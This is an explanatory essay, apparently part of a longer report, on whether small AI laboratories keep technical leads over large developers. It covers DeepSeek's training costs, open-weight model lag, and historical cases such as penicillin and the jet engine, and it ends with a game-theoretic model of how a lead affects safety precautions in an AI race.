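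None of the four has clearly led in systems or products, and only Thinking Machines has published enough for anyone to judge its ideas. It is early to expect more, since Anthropic took about two years to release its first model and another year to reach the top of a ranking. Large companies may also profit from ideas that their own laboratories failed to find. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop, and its venture fund GV invested in Flapping Airplanes.

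### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek is the usual example of a smaller laboratory that caught up cheaply. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, which works through hard problems at length before answering.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the main run took

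6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the compute Meta had used for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months earlier. V3 did better than that Llama model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with American export rules. It published the following costs, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

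| Training stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, further training on long texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, training to follow instructions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, starting from V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Press reports often gave V3's published training cost of $5.6 million as the cost of catching up with OpenAI, but according to DeepSeek's own report, that figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At perhaps $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million, or eleven times the published figure.

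DeepSeek had more chips than these. In a 2024 paper, its engineers described a cluster of 10,000 older A100s. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, some of them weaker models made for China. It put the two companies' total spending on servers at $1.6 billion. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed these estimates.

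Dario Amodei accepted the estimate of 50,000 chips in an essay that month and argued that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. He runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But Liang himself had said in a 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that it struggled to get advanced chips.

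DeepSeek is not a good example of a poorly funded group. It had a rich owner and far more hardware than a university, though less than OpenAI or Google. Its training costs were still impressively low, because a shortage of chips gave its engineers good reason to use the ones they had efficiently.

### What others took from DeepSeek

Several of DeepSeek's methods have spread. When a Transformer writes text, it keeps a list of numbers in memory for every earlier token. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses these numbers, and the company reported that its V2 model needed 93% less memory for them than its previous model did. Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, used this method in its Kimi K2 model in 2025, along with most of the design of DeepSeek's V3 model.

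Another widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek published in February 2024. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The older standard method needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO does without it by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers:

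Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

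DeepSeek trained V3's base model with GRPO, its reinforcement learning method, without showing it any worked solutions written by people. The model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Researchers at Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI have since used GRPO or variants of it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also have adopted some of DeepSeek's methods, but they don't publish enough for outsiders to know.

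OpenAI had already demonstrated the approach with o1-preview, the first widely used model of this kind, which it released on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1. But OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek led in published ideas because it explained how to train such a model and let anyone download the result.

OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that it had not done this deliberately for R1, although V3's training text came from the web and probably included some AI-written answers. If OpenAI is right, part of the saving came from work that OpenAI had already paid for.

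R1's lead in products was brief. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This claim is surely too strong, since R1 had so many users. They contrast R1 with two open-weight models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which could do many of the programming and other tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

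### Tiny models that solve puzzles

Sapient Intelligence and a Samsung laboratory in Montreal tried to do more with far smaller models. Both tested their models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

William Chen and Guan Wang, the founders of Sapient, met in high school in Michigan and later studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chen told Roytburg (2025), in *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk*, that they had refused a multimillion-dollar offer from Musk's xAI because they wanted to replace the designs that large language models use. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved difficult sudokus and found the best routes through large mazes with only 27 million parameters. One part of its network updates slowly and another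 quickly, an arrangement loosely inspired by the brain.

Sapient reported that its model scored 40% on the first version of ARC-AGI, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then tried the model itself. It scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version and 2% on the harder second version. The Foundation also found that an ordinary Transformer of similar size did almost as well as Sapient's two-speed network. Much of the gain came from a loop in which the model repeatedly revises its own answer, which Sapient's paper had hardly discussed.

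The foundation found that the training data mattered even more. Sapient had trained the model on the worked examples from the same puzzles it was later tested on. The rules allow this, since every solver sees those examples. But most of the score came from learning these particular puzzles, so the score is weak evidence that the model could solve unfamiliar problems.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung's laboratory kept the repeated revision and dropped most of the rest. Her Tiny Recursive Model, published in October 2025, is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. She reported scores of 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the second, and the foundation measured 40% and 6% on its hidden puzzles. She trained the model in a few days on four H100s, which many universities could manage.

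Neither small model ever held the overall record, but both led in performance relative to their size. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% on the original benchmark in December 2024, at a much higher cost per puzzle. Large developers soon widened the gap, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85% on the second version in February 2026. The next month, the foundation released a third version, which consists of small interactive games without instructions.

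Jolicoeur-Martineau's work is a good first demonstration because she isolated a useful idea and tested it cheaply. It doesn't show whether the idea would help a general language model, since a tiny network trained only on grids can't write text. Sapient's founders were trying to build a general system from the idea in late 2025.

### A start-up using Anthropic's model

The third route avoids the cost of training altogether. Physical Superintelligence (2026), a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced its launch on 1 September 2026. Just over nine weeks later it published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing theory since 2008.

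Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. After T reads, the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Their conjecture is that if the value of such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it.

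Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ matters only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02.

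An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts the value into the polynomial, and repeats until no remaining bit matters much. By then f is almost constant, so the computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to output "yes". For most strings, the number of reads grows only as a fixed power of T, because the proof guarantees enough influence at each step.

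The start-up's own research system ran several copies of an Anthropic model that was not available to the public. The system produced a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The proof used ideas from earlier mathematicians, and four researchers at Stanford had settled a special case in August.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know how much the start-up's system contributed compared with the model. He was surprised that the large collection of proofs OpenAI released in October didn't include one for the conjecture, since he assumed OpenAI had tried to prove it. OpenAI's apparent failure is some evidence that the start-up contributed something, but Anthropic's model may have been better suited to the problem than OpenAI's.

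A fair test of the start-up's system would be to give the same model the same problem and computing budget without it. Another would be to run the system with a weaker model. Until somebody runs such tests, the safest conclusion is that Physical Superintelligence reached the theorem first, using a model in which Anthropic led and which made the result possible.

The large developers were also proving theorems themselves. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several more results from the same month. OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI proved exactly how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. A start-up can therefore reach a particular result first using a large developer's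 model, but that developer may compete with it for the next one.

A start-up that builds on another company's model also depends on that company's permission. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf had to find other suppliers to serve its customers. A start-up's product may stop working when it loses access to a model, although results it has already obtained, such as a mathematical proof, remain valid.

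### How many months open-weight models trail

A group that builds on an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's continuing permission, but it has to wait for the weights. The newest measurement of the wait comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. He uses an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time, and calculates

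lag = D − T(S)

where D is the day a model's weights became public, S is its score, and T(S) is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least S.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It scored 337, a lag of 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that score first. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days. R1's lag had been 130 days, the time since the release of o1-preview, and Llama 3.1's had been 71 days.

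A model's lag is also shortest at release. Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no open-weight model had done better in the meantime. Some of the delay was Moonshot's choice. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company unveiled the model 12 days before it released the weights.

Other tests often give longer lags. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measure skill at computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

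| Source | Date | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 93 days |

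The choice of benchmark may explain much of the spread in estimates of how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public benchmarks may understate the lag.

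It's also hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the lag on computer security, which was six to ten months in 2025, had narrowed, while Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose slightly. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index in *Prediction* and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of three months on a related index.

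A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, even though GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

These measurements suggest that a developer can keep a publicly released ability to itself for a few months, or perhaps most of a year for skills that the usual tests don't cover well. The developer can still stay in first place after that if it keeps selling something newer and its followers remain three months behind. The real lead may also be longer than measured, because developers use models internally before releasing them. Physical Superintelligence had a model that competitors could not download or rent.

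The organisations that close the gap can also be large. Amazon is one of the world's richest companies, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory even if compressed to half a byte each. A machine with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes, so a university group would need three of them just to run the model.

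## Penicillin, the jet engine and the atomic bomb

Older technologies have also passed from small groups to large organisations. In the 1930s and early 1940s, British groups with little money did important early work on penicillin, the jet engine and the atomic bomb, and larger organisations, mostly American, then developed them much further. These cases are better documented than most AI companies, so it is easier to see who knew what, how much the work cost and how the knowledge spread.

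### Penicillin

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it. His assistants could not isolate the active substance, penicillin, and he soon turned to other work. About ten years later Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper. He and his professor, Howard Florey, decided to study the mould.

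The Rockefeller Foundation in New York gave them more than the Medical Research Council, the British government's funding body, though accounts differ on the amounts. The University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution* lists £25 from the council and £1,500 from Rockefeller for the first year. Other histories give several hundred pounds from the council and about £1,250 a year from Rockefeller.

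Norman Heatley, another Oxford biochemist, worked out how to extract penicillin without destroying it, which Fleming's assistants had failed to do. He moved it from acidic water into a solvent and then back into slightly alkaline water, which avoided the destructive step of boiling. On 25 May 1940 Florey infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. The four untreated mice died overnight. The treated mice were alive in the morning, though one died two days later.

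The Oxford group published the result that August. Researchers at Columbia University in New York read the paper, grew Fleming's mould from another laboratory's sample and treated two patients in October, four months before Oxford treated its first infected patient. Other scientists could reproduce the discovery within weeks, but nobody could yet make the drug in quantity. When Oxford treated a dying policeman, Albert Alexander, in February 1941, he improved for several days until the supply ran out. The researchers recovered penicillin from his urine, but it wasn't enough, and he died in March.

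Florey had asked British drug companies for help, but they were busy with war contracts and wouldn't commit to an unproven drug. His laboratory grew the mould in bedpans, milk churns and food tins. In the summer of 1941, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for Florey and Heatley to go to the United States and look for someone who could grow more.

They found help at a government farm research laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. They arrived on 14 July and work began the next day, according to the USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*. The Peoria staff were experts in fermentation and made three large improvements:

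1. Andrew Moyer added corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling maize, to the broth in which the mould grew. This raised the yield tenfold. The laboratory was trying to find a use for the liquor, so it tried it in nearly all its fermentations.
2. Kenneth Raper's group looked for a mould that would grow throughout a deep, stirred tank. Oxford's mould produced useful amounts only on the surface of a liquid, so it needed thousands of shallow dishes.
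3. The group's best strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a local market. Two other institutions then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce mutants that more than tripled its yield.

American drug companies hesitated too, until a senior government research official told them that penicillin was in the national interest and that they could share information without fear of antitrust prosecution. George Merck, who ran the drug company Merck, had doubted that anyone could make enough, but he changed his mind in December 1941 when he heard about the corn-steep liquor.

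Pfizer, then a fairly small chemical firm in Brooklyn, contributed the most to large-scale production. It had used a mould to make citric acid since 1919, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes, and it knew how to ferment in deep tanks. Its managers were reluctant to make penicillin because it would take up capacity they needed for profitable chemicals. They eventually bought a disused ice factory and opened the first large deep-tank penicillin plant there on 1 March 1944.

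American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1.663 trillion in 1944 and more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. Treating a serious infection took about a million units, so this was enough for roughly 21,000 patients in 1943 and 6.8 million in 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949.

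By 1944 the United States was making forty times as much penicillin as Britain. Companies and the American government had spent about $30 million on factories, a quarter of it public money. British producers had copied Oxford's surface method because it was the quickest way to start, and the Royal Navy grew its mould in empty gin bottles. British producers also faced air raids and shortages of workers and raw materials, according to *Alexander Fleming*, a historical review.

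### The quarrel over penicillin patents

Chain had wanted to patent the Oxford methods, but Florey and the secretary of the Medical Research Council objected on ethical grounds. Moyer and several American companies did patent their production methods. The British firm Glaxo paid two of these companies almost £500,000 in royalties between 1946 and 1956, and British newspapers and politicians complained that Americans had stolen the drug.

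The University of Oxford case study rejects this charge. The American patents covered the new broths, strains and tanks, none of which came from Oxford, and English law did not then allow patents on natural substances. Florey could have patented his group's extraction process, but deep-tank production had made it nearly worthless by 1946. The argument is convincing about royalties, but a patent might still have given Florey something to bargain with in 1941.

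Manufacturers also needed more than patents. Cozzoli (2025), in *Liaisons dangereuses*, a study of how knowledge of penicillin spread after the war, writes that companies couldn't patent the most important know-how because it consisted of solving production problems day by day. The Swedish company Astra took three years to produce penicillin, even with Chain as an adviser. At one point its mould grew badly, and nobody knew why until two of Chain's assistants travelled to Sweden and traced the problem to the local corn-steep liquor. All the major European drug companies bought licences and know-how from American firms. Only four small European companies managed on their own, because they already knew about fermentation or learned it quickly.

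Florey and Chain shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Fleming. Oxford made little money from penicillin but earned much more from its next antibiotic, cephalosporin, which a new government agency patented on its behalf. By 1978 annual sales of cephalosporins were more than £600 million, and trusts set up with the royalties have since given over £30 million to Florey's old department and an Oxford college.

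### The jet engine

Frank Whittle, a young officer in the Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. In his design, a spinning compressor squeezes air into a chamber where fuel burns. The hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor, then rushes out of the back, pushing the aircraft forward. The Air Ministry thought the idea impractical. When the patent came up for renewal in 1935, Whittle couldn't spare the £5 fee and the ministry wouldn't pay it, so the patent lapsed.

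Two former air force officers persuaded a firm of investment bankers to back Whittle, and together they founded Power Jets in 1936. By the end of that year the company had spent about £2,000 on its first engine, which ran on 12 April 1937. Whittle was so short of money that he often took parts from one engine to build the next, and at the start of 1940 the company still had only about 25 employees. The Air Ministry became seriously interested after a demonstration in June 1939, and an aircraft with a Whittle engine flew on 15 May 1941.

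A German jet had already flown on 27 August 1939. Hans von Ohain, a physicist from Göttingen, had started thinking about jet engines several years after Whittle, but Ernst Heinkel, a wealthy aircraft manufacturer, hired him in 1936 and gave him engineers and a workshop. That backing probably explains much of why Ohain's engine flew first. Even so, Heinkel's company lost its lead to Junkers, which had much more experience of making engines and supplied those for the Messerschmitt Me 262, Germany's main jet fighter.

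Power Jets had no factory that could mass-produce engines, so the Air Ministry gave production to the car maker Rover, whose engineers changed the design and quarrelled with Whittle. At the end of 1942, Rolls-Royce took over the project in exchange for a tank engine factory. Its version of Whittle's engine powered the Gloster Meteor, which entered service in July 1944 as the first operational Allied jet fighter.

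The design reached the United States through the two countries' air forces. General Henry Arnold, who led the American air force, learned of the engine on a visit to Britain in 1941 and had one flown over that autumn, along with drawings of a more powerful version. He chose General Electric to develop it because the company had long made turbochargers, which also combine a turbine with a compressor. General Electric's first copy ran on 18 April 1942, about six months after the British engine arrived.

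General Electric made 241 engines of its first production model, but the fighter that used them was too slow for combat. The company then designed a much more powerful engine of its own. The British engine had saved General Electric years of early work, but the company still had a lot of engineering to do.

In March 1944 the British government nationalised Power Jets for £135,000. Whittle, who had suggested nationalising the whole jet engine industry, agreed reluctantly. The government left the established manufacturers in private hands. It then merged Power Jets with a government research establishment, which could study engines but not compete with those manufacturers. Whittle resigned in early 1946. In 1948 he received a knighthood and a tax-free award of £100,000, and in 1951 the American government paid $4 million for the use of about 200 Power Jets patents.

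The lead in jet engines passed from Whittle's small company to a large British one, Rolls-Royce. Whittle lost control of his work, but Rolls-Royce was among the world's best manufacturers after the war, and American companies paid to license its engines while they caught up. With deep-tank penicillin, by contrast, British companies had to pay American ones.

### The atomic bomb

In 1939 most physicists thought an atomic bomb would need tons of uranium. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, asked how much a bomb would need if the uranium were all uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split others. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape for this chain reaction to grow. The critical mass is the smallest amount of uranium that keeps the reaction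 going.

The average distance that a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus is

λ = 1 / (nσ)

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the area of the target that each one presents. Frisch and Peierls took n as about 3.8 × 10²² and guessed that σ was 10⁻²³ square centimetres, so λ came to 2.6 centimetres. They calculated that the critical radius was about 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs only about 600 grams.

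Frisch and Peierls guessed much too high a value for σ, the fission cross-section of uranium-235. This made their estimate of the critical mass far too low, because the mass depends on the cube of the radius. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. But they were right that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry, and they worked this out without a laboratory or a budget.

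The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea at four universities. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 could explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant to separate the uranium would cost £5 million and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Britain began its own project, code-named Tube Alloys, but a huge plant would have competed with the rest of the war effort for steel, labour and electricity, and German bombers could have reached it.

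The British sent their reports to the chairman of the American uranium committee, who locked them in a safe. Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, flew to the United States in August 1941 and found that the committee's members had never seen the reports. He spent the next few weeks urging leading American physicists to take the bomb seriously. The full MAUD report reached the heads of American war research in October, and President Roosevelt approved a much larger effort within days.

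Roosevelt also proposed a joint project. The British thought they were ahead and responded coolly, which was a serious mistake. By July 1942 the minister in charge was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". The Americans restricted the exchange of information early in 1943, when they needed the British much less.

Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation in the secret Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Churchill also gave the American president a say over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. Frisch, Peierls and other scientists from Britain then moved to the United States to work on the bomb.

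The American effort, the Manhattan Project, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion. That was about a hundred times the MAUD Committee's estimate for its plant, but the Americans did much more than build what the British had designed. They tried several ways of separating uranium and also produced plutonium, a second material for bombs.

In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made it illegal to share most atomic information with any foreign country. Few members of Congress had known about the Quebec Agreement. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. British scientists who had worked in the United States remembered a great deal, but Britain had to build its own factories. The United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen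 bomb.

### What the three cases have in common

| | Penicillin | Jet engine | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group and its money | Oxford laboratory with a few thousand pounds | Power Jets, which spent £2,000 on its first engine by the end of 1936 | Two physicists with no budget, then four universities |
| Why it didn't produce at scale | British firms were busy and doubtful | It had few staff and no large factory | The plant was too expensive and within reach of bombers |
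| How the knowledge travelled | Papers, mould and Heatley | An engine and drawings | Reports, Oliphant and later a team of scientists |
| What the larger party added | Better strains, a better broth and deep tanks | Production, then more powerful designs | Uranium plants, plutonium and a working bomb |
| What the first group kept | Scientific credit, but little money | Patent income; Britain kept its engine industry | Experience, but no right to American information |

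In each case the recipients already had experience of something similar. Peoria had fermentation experts, General Electric made turbochargers, and American physicists had been studying uranium since 1939. This is the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal described, and it helps explain why a few months of contact achieved so much. The uranium reports also show that written knowledge can arrive and have no effect until somebody persuades the right people to read it.

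The first groups also lacked complementary assets, such as factories, but this affected them differently. Whittle wanted to make engines and couldn't. Florey mainly wanted enough penicillin for full trials, and his own laboratory and British companies eventually made it, so he didn't have to wait for American shipments. Calling both men simply losers would be misleading, as it would be for the AI researchers who gave away ULMFiT.

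The British government's loss was more serious because it had expected a continuing share. It gave away most of its bargaining power before it had a formal agreement, and a change in American law ended the agreement it eventually got. A small AI laboratory that shares its methods with a larger partner runs a similar risk if it relies on informal promises of access to computers or future models.

### Why AI may be different

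War made all three transfers faster, and on more generous terms, than they would have been in peacetime. The American government suspended antitrust rules for penicillin and made companies license their patents to the government, as *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* describes. Power Jets gave up its American patent fees until the war ended. Governments were also the main customers, and they cared more about quantity and speed than about price. AI companies mostly compete for private money and customers, so they have less reason to give a competitor their best work.

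Even among the penicillin producers, openness ended quickly. By 1946 American drug companies were reluctant to discuss their methods because they hoped to earn money from licences and exports. Large AI developers have similarly published less in recent years, though their earlier openness came mainly from academic habit rather than from a shared emergency like the drug companies'.

Software is also far cheaper to copy than a factory. Several governments tried to make penicillin during the war by following published papers, but none could reproduce the large-scale methods. A copy of an open-weight model works as well as the original, so a small group in AI can lose its advantage faster than Oxford did.

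Training a frontier model is more like making penicillin. It takes expensive equipment, and much of the skill is in fixing problems that nobody has written down. Engineers who have had to find out why a large training run stopped improving would recognize Astra's trouble with its corn-steep liquor. The penicillin case is therefore more useful for understanding how developers build models than how users get them.

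### Choosing cases by their outcome

The most serious limit of these three cases is that they were chosen because the lead changed hands, so they can show how a lead passes to a larger organisation but not how often it does. Suppose small groups were first with 20 inventions and larger organisations took over five of them. Anyone who studied only those five would find that the small group lost the lead every time, although the true rate was one in four.

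Small groups whose early work led nowhere are missing too. If Florey's trials had failed, few people would remember that British drug companies turned him down, and their caution would look sensible. A fair estimate would start with a list of promising first demonstrations, chosen without knowing how they turned out, and trace what happened to each.

People also remember these stories selectively. In *Penicillin and the new Elizabethans*, Bud (1998) uses penicillin to examine how a few stories about science, out of many possible ones, become famous. The story of a stolen British discovery suited a country worried about its industrial decline. It also helped persuade the government to found the agency that later patented cephalosporin.

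With nylon, a large organisation was first and stayed ahead. The American chemical company DuPont hired Wallace Carothers from Harvard in 1928 to do basic research, and his group made nylon in February 1935. DuPont patented it, worked out how to manufacture it and began selling nylon stockings across the United States in May 1940. It remained the only American producer until 1951, when it licensed a competitor under antitrust pressure. A German chemist found a similar fibre that avoided the patents, but this did not threaten DuPont's position in the United States.

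DuPont did the research, owned the patents and had the money for a factory, so it had no reason to hand nylon to anyone else. Patents protected DuPont much better than they protect AI developers, as Google found with the Transformer. But an AI company that kept a new training method secret and already had the computers to use it would be in a similar position, and outsiders might not learn that it was first.

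## How the size of a lead affects caution in a race

No competitor overtook DuPont in the five years it took to bring nylon to market. A developer of very powerful AI might need a similar lead to make its system safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a model simple enough to solve by hand to work out how much caution a lead of a given size allows. Later research supports some of their reasoning and contradicts other parts.

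### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so a team that takes more care is slower. The winner then avoids disaster with probability s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival whose AI turns out safe gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins. If e is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

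Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The follower would then win, but its chance of avoiding disaster, and so its expected payoff, would be just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

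s − D ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = D/e

or complete safety if D is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses s = 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%. In the second case, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing because it can already expect a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the leader win.

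These percentages depend on the model's arbitrary units and are not estimates of real danger. The ratio of lead to enmity is more useful, since a leader can maintain twice as much safety if its lead doubles or the enmity halves, up to complete safety.

### What teams know about one another

One would expect better information to make a race safer, but in this model it usually does the opposite. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

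| | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.4 | 38% | 76% | 59% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing has no reason to cut its safety. A small cut would change the result only if its rival were almost level, but it would add risk to every race the team would have won anyway. If the teams know each other's capabilities, a team slightly behind knows exactly how small a cut it needs to take the lead. The leader can work this out too, so it cuts its own safety to stay in front.

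The second row shows an exception. When skill matters little, a weak team that knows only its own capability takes risks. If it could also see that its rival was well behind, it could take more care. Public information is safer than private information in this case, though having no information is still the safest.

Extra competitors also make the race more dangerous when everyone's capability is public, because the leader's closest rival is likely to be nearer. With μ = 2 and e = 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

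In 2013 the three researchers thought real AI teams were close to the first case. Teams knew what staff and computers they had, but not how hard it would be to build powerful AI. Developers now know much more about one another's released models, but less about the models their competitors use only internally.

### Publishing and hiring

Under the formula, a leader also takes less care when its ideas or people move to a follower and narrow the lead. Suppose the leader in the race with an enmity of 0.4 and a lead of 0.2 publishes a method that adds 0.1 to the follower's capability. The lead halves, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

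If a researcher's move from the leader to the follower lowers the leader's capability by 0.05 and raises the follower's by 0.05, the lead falls by 0.1, as it did when the leader published. But a leader that hires its closest competitor's best people can widen its lead and be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. This suggestion conflicts with objections to hire-and-license deals on competition grounds.

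It also matters what a team publishes. The model assumes that each unit of safety costs one unit of speed. If a new safety method cut that cost to k, the same reasoning would give

s = D/(ke)

If a team published a method that halved the time needed for safety work, the leader could be just as careful as before with half the lead.

### Bostrom's case for and against openness

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and one of the three researchers behind the 2013 model, returned to the subject in 2017. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he considers what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

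Bostrom expects openness to bring mostly benefits in the short term, because more people can use a method once it is free. Openness could weaken the incentive to invest in research, but companies would still want to be able to understand and use outside research, get a head start and make their related assets more valuable. They would also need to attract young researchers, who want to publish to build their reputations. Bostrom thinks one developer choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress. He is less sure that a rule forcing every developer to be open would do the same.

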